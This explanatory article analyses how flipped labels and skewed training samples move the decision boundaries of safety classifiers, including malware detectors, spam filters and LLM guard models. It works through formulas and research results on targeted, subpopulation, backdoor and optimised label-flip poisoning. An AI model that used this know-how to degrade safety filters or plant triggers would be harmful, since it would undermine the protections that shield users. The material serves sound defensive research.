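# How flipped labels and biased sampling shift the decision boundary of safety classifiers

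## What are label flipping and biased sampling, and which classifiers do they threaten?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Spam filters, malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and the filters around AI chatbots all separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. Most of them use a rule that a learning algorithm inferred from labeled examples. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to the other. Its position depends on the examples, so faulty examples can put it in the wrong place.

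Label flipping replaces an example's correct label with a wrong one without changing the example itself, as when a phishing email is labeled "harmless". Biased sampling produces a training set in which some kinds of example appear more or less often than they will in use, which can do damage even when every label is correct. Both happen by accident and on purpose. They matter most in safety-relevant classifiers, meaning those whose misses or false alarms can cause harm.

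### How a classifier gets its boundary

The learning algorithm starts with m examples. Each consists of a description x of some input and a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For every candidate rule h, the algorithm computes the share of examples on which rule and label disagree:

(1/m) × Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here 1[…] is one for a disagreement and zero otherwise. The algorithm keeps the rule with the lowest share of disagreements, which is called empirical risk minimisation. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls this share the "empirical risk" when the labels are correct and the "empirical disagreement rate" when they may not be. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the algorithm minimises real errors only to the extent that the labels are right.

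Minimising the number of mistakes directly is hard, so developers train most practical classifiers to minimise a smoother penalty that grows with the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. The classifier usually outputs a score, such as an estimated probability that the input is harmful. The developer then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags everything that scores above it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. It moves if the developer changes the threshold or if different training data produce different scores.

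Developers normally divide their labelled data into a training set to fit the classifier, a validation set to guide choices such as the threshold, and a test set, which they hold back for a final estimate of the error rates. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of malware and harmless files, splits its data by date. The 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks form the training set and the 606,000 from the next 12 weeks form the test set, so every test file is newer than the training files.

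### A running example

Suppose that a classifier sees a single number x for each input. Among harmful examples x follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, written N(1,1). Among harmless examples it follows N(−1,1). The two classes are equally common. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives odds of e^(2x) that an input is harmful, or as a probability:

P(harmful | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

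This equals one half at x = 0, where the two curves cross, so x = 0 is the boundary with the fewest errors. The miss rate (false negative rate) is the share of harmful examples that the classifier treats as harmless, and the false alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of harmless examples that it flags. At x = 0 both are 15.9%, the share of a normal distribution more than one standard deviation to one side of its mean. Because the classes overlap, no amount of clean data would lower the total of the two rates.

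| Flag when P(harmful) exceeds | Boundary | Miss rate | False alarm rate | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | x = −1.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 27.9% |
| 0.50 | x = 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.73 | x = 0.50 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 0.90 | x = 1.10 | 53.9% | 1.8% | 27.9% |

Moving the decision boundary half a unit to the right nearly doubles the miss rate but raises the overall error by less than three percentage points, so anyone tracking only accuracy would see a mild decline.

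Developers also often don't want the boundary with the fewest errors, because a miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Anthropic, an AI company, runs safety classifiers on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models and passes flagged requests to a less capable model. It made its first biology classifier very cautious. In June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered it, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company later moved the boundary by rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch, producing new training data from them and retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's own tests. Flipped labels and skewed samples also move a boundary by changing the training data, but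 without the developer's consent.

Outside a toy example, error rates are hard to know because someone has to decide which inputs were truly harmful. Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations for signs of harmful activity, and Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Fable 5 detected 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. The other 22% is not strictly a miss rate, because it leaves out harmful conversations that both systems overlooked.

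### Who supplies the labels

Guard models are classifiers, often language models, that read a chatbot's prompts and answers and flag the harmful ones. Crowd workers or specialists label some of their training data, and other models label a growing share. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers pooled 1,918,565 raw samples from existing collections and had a language model relabel them. They kept samples whose new safety label matched the old one and used voting and expert checks for the rest. This catches many errors, but not those where the old and new labels are wrong in the same way.

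One wrong label can also lead to others when a dataset is reused. *GLiGuard* (2026) kept the safe and unsafe labels of a public dataset, WildGuardTrain, and used GPT-4.1 to label the type of harm in each unsafe item. Safe items were labeled "benign" by default, without querying GPT-4.1. A harmful prompt that was wrongly labeled safe in the original dataset is therefore automatically mislabeled "benign" as well.

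It is hard to say how many such labels are wrong. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from the related WildGuardMix collection, and the new labels matched the old for 72% of them. The other 28% can't be taken as the error rate for the whole collection, because the researchers deliberately picked prompts to which an earlier classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Their own annotators also agreed with one another only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so part of the 28% is surely dispute about what counts as harmful. The mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose and are where a guard model's accuracy matters most.

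Replacing people with models does not settle such disputes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared how five language models labelled chatbot answers from two popular safety datasets and found high rates of disagreement. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) lists inaccurate labels made by models among nine common pitfalls of security research with language models, partly because the output can look correct but contain subtle flaws.

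A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. Each of its labels marks which of two answers a person or another model preferred, so a flipped label is a swapped preference. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 matched crowd workers' preferences more than 80% of the time, which is good agreement but still leaves many pairs in dispute.

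Malware detectors mostly get their labels from antivirus vendors. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file harmless if no antivirus product detected it in a new scan at least 30 days after its first appearance, and malicious if at least five unrelated products did. The waiting period matters because no product at first detected 6,315 of the files they later labeled malicious. If the labels had been fixed on the first day, a detector would have been trained to treat all of these files as harmless.

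Spam filters learn largely from users who report messages as junk, so anyone with one or many accounts can have a small influence on the labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) lists spam filters among the systems to which outsiders can send corrupted samples directly. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on data from daily operation to keep up with gradual changes in the equipment. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), an attacker who can imitate the readings of a corrupted sensor during retraining can get the detector to accept them as normal.

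### Noise and poisoning

Wrong labels can come from carelessness or from an adversary, and the same number of them can do very different amounts of damage. Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by how the examples are selected. Under noise, chance determines which examples can be altered as the data are generated, with no limit on how many. Under poisoning, an adversary chooses the examples and can alter only a limited number. Diochnos still counts a model as noise if chance selects the examples and an adversary then decides whether to flip each one.

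The simplest kind is uniform noise, also called random classification noise in the theoretical literature, which flips every label with the same probability η. With η = 0.1 and 500 running-example inputs in each class, about 50 harmful inputs are labeled "harmless" and about 50 harmless ones are labeled "harmful", regardless of x. Theorists require η to be below one half, because at one half the labels are independent of the true class.

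Class-conditional noise can flip labels at a different rate in each class. If the rate is η₊ for harmful examples and η₋ for harmless ones, then a share 1 − η₊ of the harmful examples and a share η₋ of the harmless ones are labeled "harmful". These shares are equal when η₊ + η₋ = 1, which makes the label uninformative, so the usual condition is η₊ + η₋ < 1. One of the rates can still exceed one half. Antivirus labels plausibly have a higher flip rate for malware than for clean files, because new malware can easily pass as clean for a while, whereas a clean file seldom collects five independent detections.

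Under instance-dependent noise, the flip rate η(x) varies with the example. People mislabel hard cases more often than easy ones, so in the running example the rate should peak near x = 0. Massart noise keeps η(x) below a fixed ceiling under one half for every example, whereas Tsybakov noise lets it approach one half provided that few examples are that ambiguous. Experimenters can imitate instance-dependent noise with real annotator disagreements. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* corrupts 15% of training labels, either by flipping them at random or by replacing them with labels from annotators who disagreed with the final verdict. The second method imitates human error better because it changes labels where people actually disagreed.

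### Forms of biased sampling

Omission, duplication and weighting are the same operation at different settings. Give each example a weight wᵢ and let the algorithm minimise the weighted share of disagreements:

Σ wᵢ × 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] / Σ wᵢ

An omitted example has weight 0 and a duplicated one has weight 2. Selection happens earlier and determines which inputs are collected.

Much of this is ordinary and even sensible dataset design. Joyce and colleagues took equal numbers of malicious and harmless files each week for every file type, although real streams of files are rarely half malware. They discarded files that fitted neither definition, which removes many of the doubtful cases a working detector will meet. They also dropped near-duplicates within each week. The malicious class is still imbalanced, since 12 malware families supply 34% of its files, while 3,124 of the 6,787 families have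 five files or fewer. Each family is a subpopulation, a group of similar examples within the data, and a detector can do well on average while learning almost nothing about thousands of them.

An adversary can also bias a sample. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) caps the number of examples an attacker can insert, delete or modify. Flipping a label counts as modifying an example, and deleting examples or inserting correctly labelled ones counts as biased sampling.

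### What a poisoner may want

Some attackers poison training data to ruin the classifier for everyone, which NIST calls availability poisoning. NIST notes that plain label flipping may need a large percentage of the data to achieve this, and that the damage usually shows in standard performance measures. In an early case from 2008, researchers attacked the spam filter SpamBayes without flipping any labels. They used training messages labeled "spam" that contained many words from legitimate email. The filter then gave legitimate email higher spam scores, which caused false alarms.

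The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) uses the term label-flip poisoning only for attacks that change labels and nothing else, and clean-label poisoning for attacks where the attacker cannot change the labels. NIST notes that malware detection is often a clean-label case, because attackers can submit files to the platforms that collect them, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods assign the labels.

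Targeted poisoning aims to get one example or a handful misclassified, and removing training examples can be enough to do this. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) only removed examples, and at most the square root of the training set's size, or 100 out of 10,000. When they knew which learning method the classifier used, they got the chosen example misclassified more than 80% of the time, with a negligible change in overall accuracy.

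Subpopulation poisoning degrades the classifier on one group, such as one topic, dialect or malware family, rather than on a single target or on all inputs. According to NIST, the attack also affects members of the group that were not in the training data. NIST also reports that the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the group's size, so attacking a small group takes few of them.

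A backdoor attack trains a classifier to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. The attacker has to influence the training data and later put the trigger into an input. Most backdoors alter both inputs and labels, but *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FLIP, a framework that alters only labels. The classifier can keep its usual boundary for ordinary inputs and still pass a harmful input that contains the trigger.

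## How does a wrong label move the boundary?

A learning algorithm treats wrong labels the same as right ones, so every flipped label favours rules that misclassify that example. If noise flips all labels at the same rate, these effects cancel out, and enough data brings the boundary back to where it would be with correct labels. If the flips fall mostly on one class, the boundary moves, and a short formula gives how far. Someone who picks which labels to flip can do more damage with the same number of flips, though how much more depends on the learning algorithm.

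### Uniform noise

Suppose that a rule misclassifies a share R of all inputs and that noise flips each label with probability η. The rule can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the label is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability η(1 − R). If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes. The sum is the error rate that a developer would measure on the noisy labels:

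measured error = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

Since η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a rule with fewer true errors also has a lower measured error. In the running example with 10% noise, the boundary at x = 0 has a true error of 15.9% and a measured error of 22.7%, while the one at x = 0.5 has a true error of 18.8% and a measured error of 25.0%. The boundary at x = 0 is better on both measures. Diochnos credits this result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed the uniform noise model in 1988, and notes that it holds even when no available rule is free of errors.

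The gap between the two boundaries did shrink, from 2.9 percentage points to 2.3, and at 40% noise it would be only 0.6. Smaller gaps take more data to detect. Angluin and Laird proved that an algorithm that minimises disagreements will find a good enough rule if the number of training examples is at least

2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the true error rate the developer wants to stay below, and δ is the accepted probability of failing to do so. A developer who doesn't know η can use an upper limit on it, as long as the limit is below one half.

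The bound follows from the identity above. A rule with a true error of ε or more has an expected measured error at least (1 − 2η)ε above that of a perfect rule. If every rule's measured error on the sample is within half that gap of its expected value, no such rule can have a lower measured error than the perfect one. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives the number of examples needed. With 1,000 candidate rules and ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 8,500 examples for clean labels, 13,200 at 10% noise and 212,000 at 40%. These figures are on the high side, since Laird also proved a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

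The proof assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect. When the classes overlap, as in the running example, the same argument yields a rule whose error is within ε of the best candidate's.

If a perfect rule exists, we can also estimate the noise rate, η. The rule's measured error is exactly η, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large training set is a good estimate. This doesn't work when the classes overlap. The 22.7% in the running example could come from 10% noise, or from clean labels on classes that overlap more.

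### Noise in one class

Write p for the true probability that an input is harmful. With class-conditional flip rates η₊ for harmful labels and η₋ for harmless ones, the probability of the label "harmful" is:

P(labelled harmful) = (1 − η₊)p + η₋(1 − p) = η₋ + (1 − η₊ − η₋)p

An algorithm that minimises disagreements flags an input when this probability exceeds one half. Solving for p shows where the boundary ends up:

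p = (1/2 − η₋) / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved this result in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). If the two flip rates are equal (uniform noise), the right-hand side is one half and the boundary does not move. If harmful labels flip more often than harmless ones, the boundary moves so that the classifier flags less.

Suppose 20% of the harmful examples in the running example are labeled "harmless" and all the other labels are correct. The boundary then moves to p = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, or x ≈ 0.26. The table gives this and other cases, assuming unlimited data.

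| Labels flipped | Flags when p exceeds | Boundary | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | x = 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 20% of both classes | 0.500 | x = 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 10% of harmful | 0.556 | x = 0.11 | 18.7% | 13.3% | 84.0% |
| 20% of harmful | 0.625 | x = 0.26 | 22.8% | 10.5% | 83.4% |
| 40% of harmful | 0.833 | x = 0.80 | 42.3% | 3.6% | 77.1% |
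| 50% of harmful | 1 | none | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

When 20% of the harmful labels are flipped, the classifier misses 22.8% of harmful inputs instead of 15.9%. Its accuracy drops by less than one percentage point because false alarms fall almost as much as misses rise. When 50% of the harmful labels are flipped, the classifier stops flagging anything, even though the labels still carry information about which inputs are harmful. Flipping 20% of the labels in both classes does no lasting harm, although it puts twice as many wrong labels into the data as flipping 20% of the harmful labels alone.

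Only inputs with p between the old threshold and the new one change classification. In the 20% case, these have a 50% to 62.5% chance of being harmful. If the classes barely overlap, few inputs fall in this range, and the same noise has little effect. The damage is therefore worst for classifiers that receive many ambiguous inputs, such as guard models that screen adversarial prompts.

This kind of damage is also fairly easy to undo. The probability of a "harmful" label rises linearly with p, so a classifier that learned this probability well still ranks inputs in the right order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) shows that such a classifier has the same ROC curve (the plot of detection rate against false alarm rate across all thresholds) as one trained on clean labels. The only difficulty is finding the right threshold, which in the 20% case is 0.8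 × 0.5 = 0.4 on the noisy scale.

Natarajan and colleagues get the same correction by weighting the errors during training. They give a weight of 1 − α to passing an example labelled "harmful" and α to flagging one labelled "harmless", where

α = (1 − η₊ + η₋) / 2

With 20% of harmful labels flipped, "harmful" labels get a weight of 0.6 and "harmless" labels get 0.4, because a "harmless" label may be on a harmful example but a "harmful" label is always right. The weighted error on noisy labels is then a linear function of the true error, so the ranking of rules is correct again. A developer who doesn't know the flip rates can tune α by cross-validation, as Natarajan and colleagues did in their experiments.

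### Uniform noise with unequal costs

Uniform noise leaves the boundary alone only if the developer flags at a probability of one half, and many safety classifiers use another threshold. If the threshold is t and the noise rate is η, the classifier actually flags when

p > (t − η) / (1 − 2η)

Suppose a cautious filter is set to flag anything with a probability of harm above 0.2. In the running example with clean labels, its boundary is at x = −0.69 and its false alarm rate is 37.9%. With 10% uniform noise, it actually flags anything with a probability of harm above 0.125, so the boundary moves to x = −0.97 and the false alarm rate rises to 48.9%. At this noise level, a filter set to flag above 0.1 would flag everything and one set to flag above 0.9 would flag nothing, because the noise keeps every input's chance of being labeled "harmful" between 10% and 90%.

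Uniform noise makes cautious filters more cautious and lenient ones more lenient. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (Tripathi et al., 2019) states more generally that the best classifier is not robust to uniform noise when the two kinds of error are weighted differently.

### Noise that depends on the example

If the flip rate η(x) varies with the input but is the same for both classes, the formula for the noisy probability becomes

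P(labelled harmful) − 1/2 = (1 − 2η(x)) × (p − 1/2)

Massart noise keeps the probability of a flipped label below one half at every input, so the first factor on the right-hand side is always positive and the two sides have the same sign. The more common label at each input is therefore still the correct one. With unlimited data, an algorithm that can draw a boundary of any shape will find the correct boundary.

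Real algorithms choose from a limited set of rules, and Massart noise can change the ranking of those. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) relates measured error to true error through a covariance. With η̄ for the average flip rate and e(x) equal to 1 where the rule is wrong and 0 elsewhere, the relation is:

measured error = η̄ + (1 − 2η̄)R − 2 Cov(η(x), e(x))

The covariance is positive when a rule makes its errors where the labels are worst, which makes the rule look better than it is.

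Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of the prompts in one dialect, at random, and none elsewhere. Rule A misclassifies 10% of all prompts, all in that dialect, and rule B misclassifies 6%, all outside it. Within the dialect, a wrong prediction disagrees with the label 60% of the time and a correct one 40% of the time, so each error adds only 0.2 disagreements on average. A's errors therefore add 2 percentage points to its measured error, while B's add 6. The algorithm picks A, even though A makes more mistakes and makes them all on one group of speakers. More data with the same labeling errors would make this choice more certain.

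Known guarantees for Massart noise are correspondingly weaker. Diakonikolas and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm for linear boundaries, which Diochnos describes as a major breakthrough. Its error on the noisy labels is at most slightly above the ceiling on η(x). If the ceiling is 40% because of a few hard examples, the guarantee allows an error of about 40%, even if the average flip rate is 5%.

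### Flips that someone chooses

An adversary who can't choose which examples to corrupt may have little power. In a model that Sloan studied, the adversary gets an opportunity to flip each label with probability η, and can choose not to. Sloan proved that a sample size that suffices for uniform noise also suffices against this adversary.

The proof starts from a sample with uniform noise, in which every label the adversary may flip has been flipped, and then lets the adversary restore some of them. Each restored label reduces the perfect rule's disagreements with the sample by one and a bad rule's by at most one. The perfect rule's lead therefore never shrinks, so flipping fewer labels cannot make the algorithm's task harder.

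This argument holds only if some rule classifies every example correctly, and no rule does in the running example. There, an adversary who controls a random 20% of the labels could flip only the harmful ones. This produces the one-class noise from the table and moves the boundary to x = 0.26, whereas flipping all the labels under the adversary's control would leave it at x = 0. Sloan's theorem therefore gives little reassurance about content filters, where the classes overlap.

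Adversaries who can replace the input as well as the label are much more dangerous. Kearns and Li proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below ε if such an adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For an error below 5%, that share is 4.8%. Under uniform noise, an algorithm can tolerate any share of wrong labels below half.

Diochnos's proof uses two inputs, one common and one with probability ε. Two candidate rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one. Whenever the adversary controls an example, it gives the algorithm the rare input with the wrong label. If this happens at a rate of ε/(1 + ε), the rare input appears equally often with each label, so the algorithm can't tell which rule is right, however much data it receives. The rare input could be a rare malware family, for example. The attack combines wrong labels with biased sampling, since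 it also makes the rare input appear more often than it should.

An attacker can do serious damage by flipping labels alone if they choose which ones to flip. In an example from Diochnos, each input is a list of yes/no features, and the classifier can use only the number of features present. The classifier that fits the training set best takes a majority vote among the examples with the same count. An attacker selects counts that together cover slightly more than a share ε of all inputs and flips just over half the labels at each one. The majority label is then wrong at all of those counts, so the classifier's error is at least ε, although the attacker flipped only slightly more than ε/2 of the labels. For example, flipping just over 5% of the labels forces an error of at least 10%. Uniform noise at 5% would have no effect on the same classifier given enough data, because the correct label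 would keep its majority at every count.

Two errors per flip is also the most an attacker can cause on the training examples, provided that a perfect rule exists and the algorithm minimises disagreements with the labels. If the attacker flips a share b of the labels, the perfect rule disagrees with that share, while a rule that is wrong on a share R of the examples disagrees with at least R − b. The algorithm can select the bad rule only if R − b is no larger than b, so R is at most 2b. This limits the total number of errors but not which examples they fall on. If a malware family makes up 1% of the data and the classifier can treat it separately, flipping about 0.5% of all labels can make the classifier label the whole family benign.

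### How the loss function changes the result

The algorithm described so far looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements. Few practical algorithms do this, because the search can be too slow. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-hard even for simple rules that flag an input when certain features are all present. Developers therefore use a smoother penalty, or loss function. Most choose a convex one, whose curve never bends downwards, which makes the minimum easier to find.

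Convex penalties give some wrong labels far more influence than others. Let z be the classifier's score for an example, positive if it favours the example's label. The logistic penalty, one of the most common, is ln(1 + e^(−z)). Flipping the label changes z to −z, which raises the penalty by z. A wrong label on an example the classifier was sure about, with z = 4, adds eight times as much to the penalty as one on a borderline example with z = 0.5, whereas both would add one if the algorithm only counted disagreements.

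*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) generalizes this. For losses such as the logistic and squared loss, label noise affects the loss only through the average of label times input. With labels of +1 and −1 and m training examples, flipping the label of an input x changes that average by 2x/m. Flipping the labels of inputs far from the centre of the data changes it most.

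Six examples are enough to show how two algorithms respond differently to one flipped label. The harmful examples are at x = 1, 2 and 3, the harmless ones are at −1, −2 and −3, and one of the six labels is flipped. One algorithm finds the boundary that disagrees with the fewest labels. The other fits a straight line to the labels by least squares, with +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and puts the boundary where the line crosses zero.

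| Flipped label | Boundary with fewest disagreements | Least-squares boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | between −1 and 1 | 0 |
| The example at x = 1 | between 1 and 2 | 0.93 |
| The example at x = 3 | between −1 and 1 | 1.56 |

If the algorithm counts disagreements, the flip next to the boundary makes the classifier pass the harmful example at x = 1, while the flip at x = 3 changes nothing. Under least squares, the near flip moves the boundary to 0.93, and the classifier still classifies every example correctly. The far flip moves it to 1.56, so the classifier passes the harmful example at x = 1. Which labels most need checking therefore depends on how the classifier learns.

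With least squares, however, uniform noise does not move the boundary in expectation. It multiplies the average label at every input by 1 − 2η, which shrinks the whole fitted line by that factor but leaves the point where it crosses zero unchanged. Other losses tolerate uniform noise if their penalties for a label and its opposite always add up to a constant C. The expected noisy penalty is then ηC + (1 − 2η) times the clean penalty, which is a version of the identity for counting disagreements. According to *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018), certain losses of this type can also tolerate noise that varies by example, if the classes are fully separable. These losses are not convex, so they are harder to minimise.

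The logistic loss is one of a family of convex losses that keep falling towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the given label. Long and Servedio (2010) proved that methods based on such losses are inherently ill-suited to random label noise. This is compatible with Natarajan and colleagues' proof that logistic regression with the right weights tolerates noise, because their guarantee includes a term for how poorly the available rules fit the noisy data. That term can be small for a flexible classifier and large for one limited to straight boundaries.

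### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Its usual penalty, the hinge loss, is zero for examples well on the correct side and grows linearly on the wrong side. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) notes that Manwani and Sastry showed the hinge loss is not robust to uniform label noise. This means that such noise will mislead an SVM on some datasets, but not necessarily on all of them.

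Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, compared four ways of choosing the same number of labels to flip. They flipped 20 labels in a training set of 100 artificial examples and measured the SVMs' error on 800 clean test examples. They chose the labels at random, nearest to the original boundary, furthest from it, or with an optimisation method that looked for the most harmful combination. They tested SVMs limited to straight boundaries and SVMs with a radial kernel, which allows curved ones.

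| Data and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, straight boundary | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, curved boundary | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, straight boundary | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, curved boundary | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

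In every row, flipping the points furthest from the boundary did more damage than flipping the nearest ones, as expected from a penalty that grows with distance. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) also expect aggressive attackers to choose points far from the boundary, but say these flipped points are easier to spot because they lie far from genuine examples with the same label.

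The optimised flips consistently did the most damage. Each flip changes the classifier, which changes the effect of the next flip, so an attacker who chooses flips using only the original boundary misses the most damaging combinations. The optimised attack assumes full knowledge of the training data, so it is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Random flips hardly changed the error rate on the linear pattern, but on the parabolic pattern they nearly doubled the error of the curved classifier, from 5.1% to 9.4%. Xiao and colleagues still conclude that random flips have little effect on the error rate. In theory, the effect of uniform noise disappears with enough data, but 100 examples may not be enough. The table shows only one artificial dataset for each pattern, so small differences mean little.

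Protection against random label noise may not help against flips chosen by an attacker. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) proposed a correction that assumes every label has the same probability of being wrong and adjusts the training so that more examples help determine the boundary. When Xiao and colleagues tested the corrected SVM, it held up against random flips but still performed badly against the optimised ones.

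### Algorithms that trust single examples

More data corrects for uniform label noise only if the algorithm averages over many labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't average, because it copies the label of the most similar training example. In a region where every input is harmful and noise flips 10% of the training labels, it labels 10% of inputs safe, however large the training set is. A classifier that takes a majority vote among the nine nearest examples gets fewer than 0.1% of inputs wrong there.

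A large neural network can behave somewhat like the nearest-neighbour classifier. With enough parameters and training, the network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The boundary then bends around individual mislabelled examples and the network makes errors close to them, while its answers elsewhere may hardly change. A linear classifier has only one straight boundary, so a wrong label in one place shifts its decisions in others.

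A single wrong label can also have a large effect on an algorithm that doesn't memorise. Diochnos discusses one that starts with a rule that flags an input only if it has every possible feature, then removes each feature that is missing from some example labelled "harmful". If one harmless input with few features is labelled "harmful", the algorithm removes nearly all the requirements and the filter flags almost everything. The remedy is to remove a feature only when examples labelled "harmful" in a large sample often lack it.

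Averaging also fails when wrong labels cluster in one place. If most examples of one malware family are labelled "harmless", the nearest-neighbour classifier, the nine-way vote and a network that has memorised its labels will all usually classify that family as harmless. Their decisions on other families can stay the same, in which case overall accuracy falls by no more than that family's share of the data.

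## How does over- or under-representing some examples move the boundary?

Biased sampling can move the boundary as far as wrong labels can. If harmful examples are rarer in the training data than in actual use, the classifier flags too few inputs. As with flipped labels, a short formula gives the size of the shift. If the training data lacks a whole kind of example, the boundary for that kind depends on how the algorithm extrapolates from the other examples. Developers often try to correct a skewed sample by weighting the examples, which works for simple classifiers but is much less reliable for large neural networks.

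### Class proportions

Suppose that a developer keeps a random share s of the harmful examples and all of the harmless ones. At every input, this multiplies the odds that a training example is harmful by s:

training odds = s × true odds

An algorithm that minimises errors flags an input when the training odds of harm exceed 1, so the boundary moves to where the true odds are 1/s. In the running example the true odds are e^(2x), which puts the boundary at x = ln(1/s)/2. Discarding half of the harmful examples moves it to x ≈ 0.35 and raises the miss rate from 15.9% to 25.7%. Including every harmful example twice (s = 2) moves it the same distance in the other direction. The table assumes unlimited data and that harmful and harmless inputs are equally common in deployment. Its last column gives the share of harmful labels that someone would have to flip to get the same boundary.

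| Harmful examples kept | Boundary | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Equivalent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200% (duplicated) | x = −0.35 | 8.9% | 25.7% | 82.7% | – |
| 100% | x = 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0% |
| 80% | x = 0.11 | 18.7% | 13.3% | 84.0% | 10% |
| 50% | x = 0.35 | 25.7% | 8.9% | 82.7% | 25% |
| 20% | x = 0.80 | 42.3% | 3.6% | 77.1% | 40% |
| 10% | x = 1.15 | 56.0% | 1.6% | 71.2% | 45% |

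Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule for a change in the base rate, which is the share of harmful inputs in a population. If the base rate is b in training and b′ in use, the rule in terms of odds is:

odds in use = training odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose a detector trained on EMBER2024, where half of the files are malicious, gives a file a 90% chance of being malicious, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of files in use are malicious, the correct odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, and the chance is about 8%. The developer can make this correction without retraining, but Elkan states that the mix of examples within each class must be the same in training and in use.

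Developers also change class proportions on purpose. By Elkan's theorem, multiplying the number of harmless examples by t/(1 − t) makes an algorithm that flags at a probability of one half behave as if its threshold were t. For a cautious filter with a threshold of 0.2, that means keeping a quarter of the harmless examples, which moves the boundary in the running example to x = −0.69, the same place the lower threshold would put it. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that class weights can make the same adjustment.

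Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and moving the threshold afterwards. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately and uses the class frequencies only to estimate the base rate, so there is little reason to expect rebalancing to improve its decisions. Class proportions have little effect on how decision trees grow, but the usual pruning methods are very sensitive to rare classes. Elkan reports that when all classes but one are rare, the C4.5 algorithm often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns everything to the common class, which would make a detector for rare attacks miss all of them.

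### How many omissions equal one flip?

Flipping a share ρ of the harmful labels moves the boundary to p = 0.5/(1 − ρ), as the previous section showed. The odds at that point are 1/(1 − 2ρ), so the boundary is the same as if the developer had kept a share s = 1 − 2ρ of the harmful examples. Flipping half of the harmful labels therefore has the same effect as deleting every harmful example. Each flip counts as two omissions because, near the boundary, it removes a "harmful" label and also adds a "harmless" one in the same place.

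With 500 examples in each class, flipping 100 harmful labels moves the boundary as far as deleting 200 harmful examples or adding 333 correctly labelled harmless ones. Each addition moves it less because a random harmless example usually lies far from the boundary. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines separate adversaries who can flip, add or remove up to b examples. The same b allows different amounts of damage in each case.

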